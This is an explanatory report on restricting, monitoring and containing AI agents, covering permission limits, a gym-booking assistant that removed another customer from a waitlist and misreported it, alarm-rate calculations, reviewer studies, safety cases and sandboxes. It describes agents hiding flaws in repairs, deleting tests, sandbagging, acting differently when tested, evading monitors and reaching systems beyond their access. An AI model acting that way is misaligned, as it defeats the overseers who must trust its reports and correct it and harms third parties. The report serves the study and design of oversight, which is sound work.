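| Network | Components from an approved catalogue, which the company copies onto its own network | Every outside address | The agent can't search the web for a known solution or use a component too new for the catalogue |
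| Machines | One test machine on which to run the program | The live service and the machines that store model weights | The service stays down until an engineer restarts it |
| Logs | To read the program's error messages | Changing or deleting any log | Almost nothing, though somebody else has to clear a full disk |
| Its own permissions | To ask for more | To change them itself | Reasonable requests take longer |

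Protecting the logs has almost no downside, so a company has little excuse for not doing it. Cutting off the web makes coding agents much less useful, because they look things up all day, as programmers do.

The risk of a permission also depends on what else the agent can do. An agent that can both read secrets and send data out, for example by browsing the web, is more dangerous than one that can do only one of these. If the company decides that web access is worth having for this job, it can offset the added risk by setting stricter limits on which passwords the agent can read.

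All these refusals together would still not prevent the hidden flaw in the repair, because any permission to make good changes to code also allows bad ones. The company would have to catch the flaw when somebody reviewed the repair.

### The gym-booking assistant

A case from Australia is a good test of these measures because the task seemed harmless. A man identified in news reports as Andrew used OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes. According to Information Age, the assistant found a way round the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The assistant removed the person in first place, then told him that it had "tested this", that the change had gone through, and that he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it said it couldn't.

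ABC News broke the story on 10 August 2026, though the AI Incident Database dates the event to 30 April. Much of the story rests on Andrew's account and his exchanges with the assistant. He works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers sceptical. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took the story seriously enough to publish advice the day after the ABC's report, but it cited that report and didn't mention any investigation of its own.

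If the account is accurate, all three kinds of limit were weak. Andrew evidently didn't intend the assistant to throw anyone off the list, since he asked it to undo the change. But he hadn't told it not to, and his request was awkward because a person can move up a queue only if somebody ahead leaves or loses their place. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported that the gym's booking system had no safeguard to stop one customer from cancelling another's reservation.

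Most of the measures in the joint guidance would have made no difference. The gym's website would have been on any list of approved addresses. A separate identity and a short-lived password would have let the gym identify who was making the request, but that doesn't help if the gym never checks what that person is allowed to do. Least privilege would have helped only if applied strictly. The assistant couldn't have sent the request that removed the stranger if Andrew had given it a tool that could only book and cancel his own classes, instead of a much more general one.

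Human approval looks more promising, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends it for dealings with third-party services or other users. Software that made the assistant ask before cancelling anything would probably have stopped it. A rule that it must ask before doing anything irreversible might not have, because the assistant treated the removal as a test and seems to have discovered only afterwards that it couldn't put the customer back.

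The agency also repeats its advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking a gym class is such a task by any ordinary standard, but it was dangerous here because of what the assistant could reach while doing it. An organisation that classifies jobs by how important they sound will also overlook this danger.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told PBS that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions don't explicitly set out. That is a fair description of the gym case, but it would be too broad as a general test. The coding agent takes dozens of such steps in every repair, and the engineer uses it to avoid having to list them.

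Two people interviewed by Information Age placed much of the responsibility on the gym. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University said that AI hadn't created the flaw, only found it faster than a person would. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio blamed the combination of the user's goal, the assistant's autonomy and the gym's missing checks, and thought that good security should have covered all three. An AI developer can restrict its agent carefully and still depend on every other system the agent touches to enforce its own limits.

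### Whether tight limits make agents useless

One objection to these restrictions is that they defeat the purpose of using an agent, which is useful because nobody has to plan its steps. The engineer doesn't know where the fault is, so she can't say in advance which files and passwords the agent will need. If she grants access only for the faults she expects, the agent will fail on the ones she doesn't, which are the ones she most needs help with. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* acknowledges that the flexibility that makes an agent useful also makes least privilege hard to apply, since developers are tempted to hand over a broad set of tools and passwords at the start.

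Many organisations seem to have given in to this temptation. In a survey by the security company Delinea, which O'Reilly cites, 74% of organisations said that AI agents and other non-human users need standing access, meaning permissions that never switch off, to keep services running. The survey measures what organisations believe and can't show that their services would fail without standing access, but it suggests how much resistance short-lived credentials will meet.

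An agent can start with very little access and ask for more when it needs it. Suppose a company's agent makes 200 repairs a week, and narrow permissions are enough for 180 of them. If each of the other 20 needs a request that takes an engineer five minutes, the requests take 100 minutes a week. Granting all the access in advance would save that time, but 180 repairs would then run with access they didn't need. These numbers are invented, and the tradeoff might well be different with 150 requests a week, but a company can count its own requests.

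Software can make some of these decisions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes systems that filter an agent's tools at each step, and another, PAuth, that works out permissions from the wording of the task. This saves the engineer time, but the wording may be ambiguous, and an attacker who can alter it may gain broader access than anyone intended.

The same work argues that a test of such a system should count wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks the system stops, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria. AISI planned "careful measurements of costs and user friction" for its work on safeguards against misuse, but its Control section includes no such plan. ControlArena's design would allow these measurements because its agents have legitimate tasks to complete as well as acts of subversion to attempt. A tester could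 tighten the permissions and measure how much less often the agents succeed at each.

The six agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until standards mature. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. This is sensible advice for a water company, but an AI developer racing its competitors will find it harder to follow, and AISI can't force it to.

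Access restrictions offer the least protection in the work AISI cares about most, which is safety research. A company can keep a research agent away from model weights and the open internet without losing much. But the agent can't do its job unless it can design experiments, edit research code and report results, and that access is enough to sabotage the research.

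## Monitoring agents and having people review their actions

As with the hidden flaw in the repair, the coding agent can also misuse a permission that it needs for honest work. An agent allowed to delete files in its own copy of the code can remove an unused file, or it can remove the test that would have exposed a fault in its repair. To tell the two apart, somebody has to check what the engineer asked for, what the agent has done so far and what the file was for.

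AISI's second line of defence is therefore monitoring. Another AI model checks what the agent does, and a person reviews anything it flags as suspicious. The model does the first check because no company could pay people to read everything its agents do. Human review is still needed because the monitor will often be wrong, and because someone has to decide what to do when an alarm is real.

AISI's Autonomous Systems team expected to build tests that would identify when a model needs monitoring by a separate AI system, rather than assuming that every model does. One test would measure whether a model could weaken the protection of model weights without its existing human supervisors noticing. A company whose models could not do this could have argued for keeping its existing supervision without adding an AI monitor.

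### Blocking an action or finding it afterwards

A monitor can check an action before it happens and stop it, or it can review the record after the action has taken effect, which is called offline monitoring. Taylor and colleagues describe blocking actions before they cause harm as a core approach. But the internal monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI have written about is offline, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything on internal monitoring.

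When review happens after the agent has finished, the agent never has to wait, and a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time without stopping legitimate work. The reviewer can also see the whole job, including what the agent did with a file it had no obvious reason to open. Blocking an action means judging it before seeing what the agent would do next. If a person has to make that decision, an agent that triggers an alarm at midnight may sit idle until morning.

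Later review is less useful when the harm can't be undone. If an agent has copied the model weights to an outside machine, an alarm an hour later helps with the investigation but does little else. With a rogue internal deployment, the company can still shut down its own machines, though it can't be sure what the model did in the meantime. Sabotaged research leaves the most time for review, since a company could discover it weeks later and lose only the work, provided nobody had relied on the results.

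It makes sense, then, to block actions where a mistake would be permanent and review the rest afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and using the same criteria to decide which need human approval. They also suggest a useful middle course: automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The coding agent might lose its network connection but keep reading code while it waits for a reviewer.

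GovAI wants companies to report how long they take to detect an attack. Outsiders need that figure to judge a system that reviews actions after they happen, because a day's delay could be acceptable for research but too long to prevent the theft of model weights. AISI has moved towards faster checks in its own work and now monitors evaluations as they run.

### What a small error rate does to a day's alarms

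Serious misbehaviour is presumably rare, so even an accurate monitor can create a lot of review work. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Reviewers would have to check about 1,000 harmless actions a day to find 9 harmful ones.

The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions, but it also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,009 alarms, of which only 9, or roughly one in 112, are real. At five minutes each, the alarms take 84 hours to review, which would occupy more than ten people for a full eight-hour day.

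The company can reduce the work by improving the monitor or by narrowing the agents' permissions. In the table, the better monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions instead of 1%. The narrower permissions make 8 of the 10 harmful actions impossible. They also prevent 80% of the harmless actions from touching anything important, so those actions don't need checking.

| | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Harmful actions missed by the monitor | Review time a day |
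|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 84 hours |
| Better monitor | 9 | 100 | 1 | 9 hours |
| Narrower permissions | 1.8 | 200 | 0.2 | 17 hours |
| Both | 1.8 | 20 | 0.2 | Under 2 hours |

The better monitor saves reviewers more time, and more of its alarms are real, about one in 12. But it still misses one harmful action a day. Narrower permissions leave the alarms as unreliable as before but reduce the misses to one every five days, because they prevent harmful actions that the monitor would otherwise have to catch. For a company worried about a single theft of its model weights, fewer misses matter more than saving reviewers' time.

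The second row is also optimistic, because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to flag only actions that look very suspicious, which makes the monitor miss more harmful ones. If its catch rate fell from 90% to 70%, the reviewers would still have only about nine hours of work, but three harmful actions a day would get past the monitor instead of one.

All these figures are invented, and the 90% is the least trustworthy. A real figure would have to come from adversarial tests, as would the barriers' failure rates, and it may not stay accurate because AISI found in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

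The reviewers make mistakes too. They see only what the monitor flags, so a harmful action is caught only if both the monitor and the reviewer judge it correctly. In the earlier example of the stolen password, either the network filter or the reviewer could stop the theft. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and the reviewers correctly judge 80% of those, the company catches 72% and misses the other 28%. Reviewers can spare the company from acting on false alarms, but they can't catch anything the monitor missed.

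Spending one minute on each alarm would also cut the review time, from the original 84 hours to 17. When the agenda came out, researchers had hardly studied how much accuracy reviewers would lose by reading faster.

### Studies of real reviewers

Earlier control research mostly used AI models in place of human auditors. Models are convenient for this because they can review ten thousand records overnight and repeat the review the next day with one setting changed. But a model's accuracy is weak evidence of how accurately a tired engineer would review the same records. AISI said it was "excited to see" research on real people, and that it might itself study what helps them succeed, such as their existing skills, the time they spend on each record and their tools. Its March 2025 post had already suggested that tests of control measures might need to estimate how accurately people work under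 time pressure.

The closest study to the one AISI asked for appeared in November 2026. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and produced 12 further versions with deliberately misleading conclusions. Twenty-five people then completed 104 reviews, with 90 minutes of working time for each. They had the full record of the work, could use AI assistants and run their own experiments, and knew that about half the projects were sabotaged.

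The reviewers did little better than guessing. They expressed more suspicion about the sabotaged project in 59% of comparisons with an honest one, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 50% expected by chance. Setting a lower bar for suspicion raised the share of sabotaged projects they caught from 51% to 82%, but it also raised the share of honest projects they wrongly flagged from 31% to 73%.

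The study bears on each of the factors AISI named, though it has too few reviewers to settle any of them:

- **Skills.** Among the 15 people who described their background, experience in machine learning or AI safety had no clear relationship with success. Practice didn't visibly help either, even though reviewers learned the right answer after each attempt.
- **Time.** The 59% was up from 51% after the first half hour, but this could be chance.
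- **Tools.** Nearly everyone used AI agents, so there was no real comparison group. The best AI models, working without people, probably identified more of the problems than the human reviewers did.

Adding reviewers looked more promising than giving one reviewer more time. Three separate half-hour reviews together identified 39% of the most serious problems, compared with 25% for one 90-minute review. The 39% figure is only achievable if someone can pick out the correct diagnoses from three conflicting reports.

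Shenoy and colleagues also calculated that if only one project in a hundred were sabotaged and reviewers performed as they did in the study, just 1.6% of the projects flagged would be sabotaged, and the rest would be false accusations against honest agents.

The study may be too pessimistic. One person did all the sabotage and knew the honest result beforehand, which an agent working on a new question would not. Judging a whole research project is also much harder than judging one suspicious network request. But review could work less well in practice than in the study, because few companies would spend 90 minutes on every alarm, and the study's reviewers expected sabotage half the time. The results are most worrying for safety research, where access limits help least and a company would most want to rely on review instead.

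People can fail to stop a dangerous action even when they review an agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent in a test environment. The agent asked permission before running commands, and once in each session the researchers replaced a request with an obviously dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

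Anthropic had a product to promote, an automated check that the article says will replace most of these requests. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and nobody had told them to look out for danger. A reviewer whose only job is examining alarms should do better. But the drop over a session is worrying for the reviewers in the calculation, who would see more than 100 false alarms for every real one. If they caught only 5% of the 9 real alarms, the company would stop about one harmful action every two days, out of 20 attempted.

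*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how people oversee agents, first through 12 people's everyday use of AI and then in a controlled study with 36 people. The first part found that users often did not notice lapses in their oversight, so asking reviewers whether they are still paying attention is a weak check.

A company can measure it instead by running invented attacks through the system and counting how many the reviewers report. GovAI recommends publishing that share, along with the share of invented attacks that reach a reviewer and the share of agents' work that is monitored. An outsider needs all three to estimate how many attacks the company detects. If 95% of the agents' work is monitored, 90% of the attacks in that work reach a reviewer, and reviewers report 80% of those, the company detects about 68% of all attacks. So far Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag invented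 attacks, but not how many of these attacks reach a person. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags everything its employees flagged independently, which is reassuring only if the employees notice more than the obvious cases.

It may also help to ask people different questions, such as whether they approve of an agent's plan. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands, but they reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or efficiency, not safety, but they show that people read the plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) also found that software developers plan jobs with their agents and set limits beforehand, as well as watching the agents work and reviewing the results.

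Some of the developers' shortcuts are riskier. Because agent-written code is hard to review, developers may treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. That is reasonable only if the company has also removed the coding agent's permission to change or delete the tests.

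## How a safety case would show that the limits hold

An AI company can narrow its coding agent's permissions, monitor its actions and hire people to review the alarms, and still not know whether the agent is safe enough to use. A safety case is meant to supply the argument that connects the company's evidence to a conclusion about safety. That evidence includes the list of permissions, a record of failed attacks and an estimate of how often the reviewers make mistakes.

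*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the coding agent, the objective might be to keep the chance that it leaks a password in a year below one in a thousand. The scope is the setting the claim covers, which here is this model, with these permissions and this monitor, repairing the company's own software. The evidence would include test results, and the argument would explain why those results are enough to support the claim. If the company later connected the agent to the internet, the agent would be outside the scope and the company would need a new safety case, even if the earlier test results were good.

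The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A company that has never tested its agent therefore has no safety case, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### Where safety cases come from

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Elsewhere, in energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies had usually shown that something was safe by following design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt this approach, because a company could follow every rule without examining the safety of the whole system. Defence, aerospace and self-driving car companies now use safety cases too. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Critics say safety cases create false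 assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and almost as hard to review.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In safety engineering, work on a safety case starts when development starts and continues until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly write theirs for a finished model, to justify deploying it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They also criticise a template by AISI researchers for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without an argument explaining how the evidence supports the claim. The danger is what engineers call "paper safety", in which a document merely approves a decision someone has already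 made.

AISI can reasonably reply that it never offered its work as a finished case. In 2024 it wrote in *Safety cases at AISI* that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time. It planned to write "sketches" instead, partly by guessing at details, to find out which evidence was missing. That is a good use for an incomplete argument, but a developer that used such a sketch to approve a real system couldn't rely on the same defence.

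### The agent that must not leak

The agenda's example is one of these sketches, the one behind Mylius's hazard analysis. The AI company in it has to show that a hypothetical agent, used internally, won't leak sensitive information. The company runs an exercise in which a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, tries to get data out past the control measures. According to AISI, the case then depends on three claims:

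1. The red team adequately drew out the model's ability to steal data.
2. The control measures work at least as well in use as they did in testing.
3. The developer extrapolates cautiously from the test results to the chance of a leak in use.

All three have to be true. The safety case fails if the company later switches off the monitor that was tested, however good the red team was, or if the testers were poor, even when the test conditions are reproduced exactly.

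### Whether the testers tried hard enough

Suppose the red team has the coding agent try to send out a planted password, and every attempt fails. Either the controls are strong or the attacks were weak. AISI counts a red team's failure as evidence of safety only if there is good reason to think the team was capable and had an incentive to succeed. A developer could support this by reporting who the testers were, how long they worked, what they knew about the defences and what they stood to gain by breaking them.

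A stronger attack may still exist. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A developer that relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

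Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish the minimum a model is able to do, but not the maximum. They consider this a bigger problem for control than for misuse. When a person is misusing the model, testers only need to be better than that person at getting it to do dangerous work. But a misaligned model acting for itself might use abilities that no tester found.

An agent might also hide its capabilities by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call "sandbagging". In a control test the red team instructs the agent to attack, so an agent that wanted to look harmless could attack badly on purpose. One response is to train the model further on examples of successful attacks until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the examples, but it can't bring out a kind of attack that no human has thought of. AISI planned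 a similar approach, altering a model's weights to create a more realistic red-team AI. Earlier research had mostly used an ordinary model inside human-written attack software.

The company can also have skilled people play the agent. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that one of its researchers did this inside Anthropic and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard. As long as people are better at attacking than the model, a defence that stops the people should also stop the model. This is probably the best reply to Barnett and Thiergart, but it gets weaker as models catch up with human experts.

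### Whether the measures work as well in use

The second claim is easiest to defend if the company tests the agent with the same permissions, monitor and reviewers it will have in use, records every later change, and keeps running simulated attacks on the live system.

Conditions can differ from those a safety case assumes without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had configured it wrongly and left them connected to the open internet. These were tests, not ordinary use, but a safety case that assumed the models had no internet access would have been wrong from the first day.

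A company may also leave some of its agents unmonitored. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic disclosed an instance of this in August 2026, in which unrestricted agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Even monitors that had done well in testing could not protect against agents that nobody had connected to them.

The work itself can change too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added safeguards and then restored limited access. It concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports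 that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before broader internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards.

The institute's answer is to rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. This fits safety engineers' preference for a safety case that stays open to revision for as long as the system is in use. But a company can learn from failures in use only if it survives them, and it can't recover stolen model weights. Gradual deployment therefore supports the second claim best when the early stages withhold any access that would make a failure permanent.

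Even if testing matched use exactly, the match wouldn't last, because models change and are becoming harder to monitor. Buhl and colleagues therefore give their illustrative safety case an expiry condition. The case includes a margin for one year of expected improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and the developer has to write a new case once improvements have used up that margin.

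### What 300 clean tests can show

The third claim concerns the prediction drawn from test results. Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts to get a password past the controls, and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of all 300 failing would be (1 − *p*)^300.

With a true leak rate of 2%, that chance is only about 0.2%, so a clean record would be very surprising. With a rate of 0.1% it is 74%, so a clean record would be quite ordinary. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

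(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of such attempts would succeed. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

Suppose the agent carries out 10,000 similar tasks a month and tries to leak the password in every one. At a rate of 1%, it would succeed 100 times a month. The tests don't rule out that many leaks, though the true number might be zero.

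| Clean tests | Highest leak rate not ruled out | Leaks a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

One leak of model weights a month is still far too many. To be 95% confident that the chance of any leak in a year is below 1%, the developer would need about 36 million tests without a leak. Buhl and colleagues illustrate a much stricter objective, keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. No developer could show that by counting failed attacks. It would have to combine several barriers, and multiplying their failure rates is valid only if no shared cause can defeat them together.

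The figure of 100 is pessimistic in one way, because it is calculated as if nobody reacts to blocked attempts. If every blocked attempt raised an alarm and the company shut the agent down at the first one, an agent with a 1% success rate would have only a 1% chance of leaking anything before the shutdown, however many tasks the company had planned. This argument is strong, but it depends on the company recognising a blocked attempt as an attack. Agents that overstep in ordinary work set off similar alarms, so a busy reviewer may dismiss the alarm.

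It also treats 1% as the agent's chance of success on every task, but 1% is an average across tasks. Suppose the controls work perfectly on 99% of tasks and not at all on the remaining 1%. An agent attacking at random would usually get caught, but one that could recognise the weak tasks would wait for one and succeed at the first attempt. A developer extrapolating cautiously would therefore look for the worst kind of task as well as report the average.

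### When the bound fails

The calculation is sound, but it depends on assumptions that a developer may find hard to defend. One is that the tests are independent. If the red team wrote 30 attacks and ran each one ten times, and repeats of the same attack always gave the same result, it has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5%.

The tests also have to resemble the agent's real work. Barnett and Thiergart point out that results from a set of test tasks support statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set, but real work doesn't come from a standard set. If the red team tested only short repairs, the 1% bound doesn't apply to an agent that spends a week rebuilding a database. In 2025, AISI observed that existing control research typically assumed an attack over a fairly short time.

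A report of no failures is also reliable only if every leak would have been noticed. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in its cyber tests and found three. It had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. This is much stronger evidence, but it still depends on what the search could detect.

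The most serious problem is an agent that behaves differently in tests. AISI planned tests for three versions of this. A model might do something harmful so rarely that a small number of tests would miss it. If it did so on one task in 1,000, for instance, it would have a 74% chance of passing 300 tests and would then do it about ten times a month. The developer can reduce this risk by running more tests, but that doesn't help if the model waits for a date after testing has normally finished, or if it recognises tests and holds back. Such a model would pass any number of tests, and the bound given by the formula would keep falling even though the model was no safer.

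The developer can try to make tests indistinguishable from real work, or look for signs that the model has recognised a test. AISI was investigating both the model's written reasoning and its internal workings for such signs. Until these methods are reliable, the developer can honestly claim only that the leak rate is below 1% if the agent tried as hard in the tests as it would in use.

### Why control stops scaling

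AISI's view that control stops being reliable past some level of capability follows fairly naturally from the three claims. The first requires testers who can match the agent's best attack, the second requires people and monitors to keep understanding what the agent is doing, and the third requires today's results to be a fair guide to tomorrow's model. All three requirements become harder to meet as the agent gets more capable, so a developer can't easily make up for a weak claim with a strong one. AISI doesn't say at what level control becomes unreliable. Part of its plan was to work out how a control safety case would have to change for more capable systems, which might show which claim fails first.

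The limit could move if researchers build better monitors or find better ways for people to check difficult work, but a company can't base a safety case on progress that hasn't happened yet.

This is why AISI also works on alignment, which would make an agent less likely to attempt an attack. Suppose researchers could show that the coding agent would try to leak data in at most one task in 10,000. With 10,000 tasks a month and a 1% chance that an attempt succeeds, the ceiling would fall from 100 leaks a month to about one in eight years, far lower than either result would give alone.

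Showing that the limits hold is the difficult part, since an agent that hides its abilities in tests could hide its intentions too. AISI therefore wanted to combine experiments with what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if its training has converged, which roughly means settled on a stable result. Researchers would still need separate evidence that the training had converged. A guarantee may also hold only on average, so the system could still give the rare dishonest answer that ordinary tests miss.

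AISI couldn't do all of this itself. As of March 2025, it had recently set up a fund offering academics and non-profits grants of up to £200,000 for safety and security research, and it especially wanted to fund work on alignment methods and ways to test them.

### What developers have published

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published a full control safety case for a real system by early December 2026. Anthropic's risk reports come closest. The first, Anthropic (2025), was a pilot covering Claude Opus 4, and the company noted that its safety policy didn't yet depend on it. Anthropic chose the name "risk report" to make clear that it wasn't arguing that it had achieved a risk level set in advance. A safety case needs such a level because its evidence has to prove something definite.

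By August 2026 the argument had become much more detailed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment. The first, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, partly serves the same purpose as AISI's claim about drawing out a model's full ability. Other claims cover how likely various kinds of misalignment are, whether the company's measures would prevent catastrophe, and whether it has considered the right threats. The report also lists ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

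Anthropic's argument relies much more on alignment than AISI's example does. The closest match to AISI's scenario is a model with serious, undiscovered misalignment across nearly everything it does. Anthropic considers this "very unlikely", and claims only that its measures would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if it did happen. A control safety case would have to show that the measures are more than somewhat likely to prevent that harm, without relying on such misalignment being unlikely.

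Reviewers outside the company have found the arguments useful but incomplete. METR (2026) considered several parts of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 weak and in need of more analysis and experiments. It would also have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that could not have been available when the company was deciding whether to release it.

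In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two newer models rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had also said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The added caution was sensible, but if the written arguments support one rating and the company believes another, its judgement depends on something the arguments leave out, which a reviewer can't check.

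The outside review of the August report was limited as well. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, review the assessment with access to internal messages, documents and code. That access may well help the model catch errors that outsiders can't see, but its approval is weak evidence that models like it can be trusted.

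## Containment and how it is tested

Containment means keeping an agent's effects inside a chosen boundary. Suppose a company runs the coding agent on a separate test machine with no network connection and a database of invented customers. The agent might delete the database, fill the disk or crash the machine, but the live service would carry on as before. The company can test whether the agent's effects stay inside that boundary, although nobody can yet test directly whether an agent means well.

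### Containment and control

Control also has to prevent harm an agent does with access its operator rightly gave it, such as the hidden flaw in the coding agent's repair. A stronger boundary wouldn't contain the flaw, because the company wants the repair to pass through the boundary.

Containment's main advantage is that it works whatever the reason for an agent's behaviour. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a password that never enters the sandbox and so cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an outside attacker or the model itself. A firm boundary can also reduce the need for human approval. Anthropic's coding agent asked for permission 84% less often when it ran in a sandbox that blocked the network by default and allowed changes only in the user's workspace.

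But a containment boundary may allow more than its designers realize. In a case Anthropic describes, data left one of Anthropic's products through an internet address on the approved list, even though the sandbox worked as designed. The company wanted to control where the data could end up, but had only limited where the agent could connect. It concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there.

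Control can fail while containment holds, as a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two US security agencies shows. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. ("Super intelligence" is their term for advanced AI.) The limits can be implicit, and nobody outside the company has to be harmed. An unauthorised payment could therefore count even if the agent made it from an account it had permission to use.

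NIST's definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker prompted. If a hidden instruction in a downloaded component made the coding agent send data to a stranger, containment would have failed, but the failure would not count as a control incident. So a company that counts only containment failures or only control incidents will miss some of the other.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show the difference between agents escaping isolation and agents misusing access they were given. In its own cyber tests, AISI used virtual machines to isolate the agents from its other systems but deliberately gave them internet access. AISI stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes the problem as capability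 that was broader than the agents' intended authority. OpenAI's models, by contrast, got round their isolation before they broke into Hugging Face. Stronger isolation would have helped OpenAI, but AISI needed to give its agents less access or monitor their use of it more closely.

### Whether people can contain what they can't see

Developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after that summer's incidents. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that this leaves a gap, because containment and control both depend on detection, and the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

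This claim is right about control, because only someone who examines a repair can tell whether it was made honestly. It is too strong for containment, since a machine with no network connection keeps an agent off the internet whether or not anyone is watching.

People do need to see whether the boundary exists. Better detection would not have strengthened the containment in Anthropic's misconfigured cyber tests, but it could have alerted the company that a boundary was missing.

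Stronger isolation can also make detection harder. Anthropic found that the virtual machine containing one of its products also kept out customers' security software. Administrators could collect logs afterwards, but that doesn't replace live monitoring. A developer that responds to a breakout only by adding isolation may therefore end up knowing less about what its agents do. This trade-off is a better reason to take Verma's argument seriously than the claim that unseen agents can't be contained at all.

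### What happens inside a sandbox

A sandbox is the usual way to contain an agent during a test. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, describes how this works in Inspect, AISI's open-source software for testing AI models. The model itself normally stays outside the sandbox. Suppose a tester gives the coding agent a broken program to repair:

1. Inspect sends the task to the model, which runs on its developer's servers or on other machines set aside for it.
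2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the program's files.
3. Inspect, which also runs outside the sandbox, sends the command in.
4. The command runs inside the sandbox, and Inspect collects the output. By default it keeps at most 10 megabytes.
5. Inspect passes the output back to the model, which decides what to do next.
6. When the task ends, Inspect deletes the sandbox. Every task gets a new one, so agents working on different tasks can't interfere with each other's files.

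When people say that an agent has escaped from a sandbox, they usually mean that its commands have affected something outside it, not that the model has moved. This kind of sandbox does not by itself protect the model's weights, which are stored on other machines and need their own boundary.

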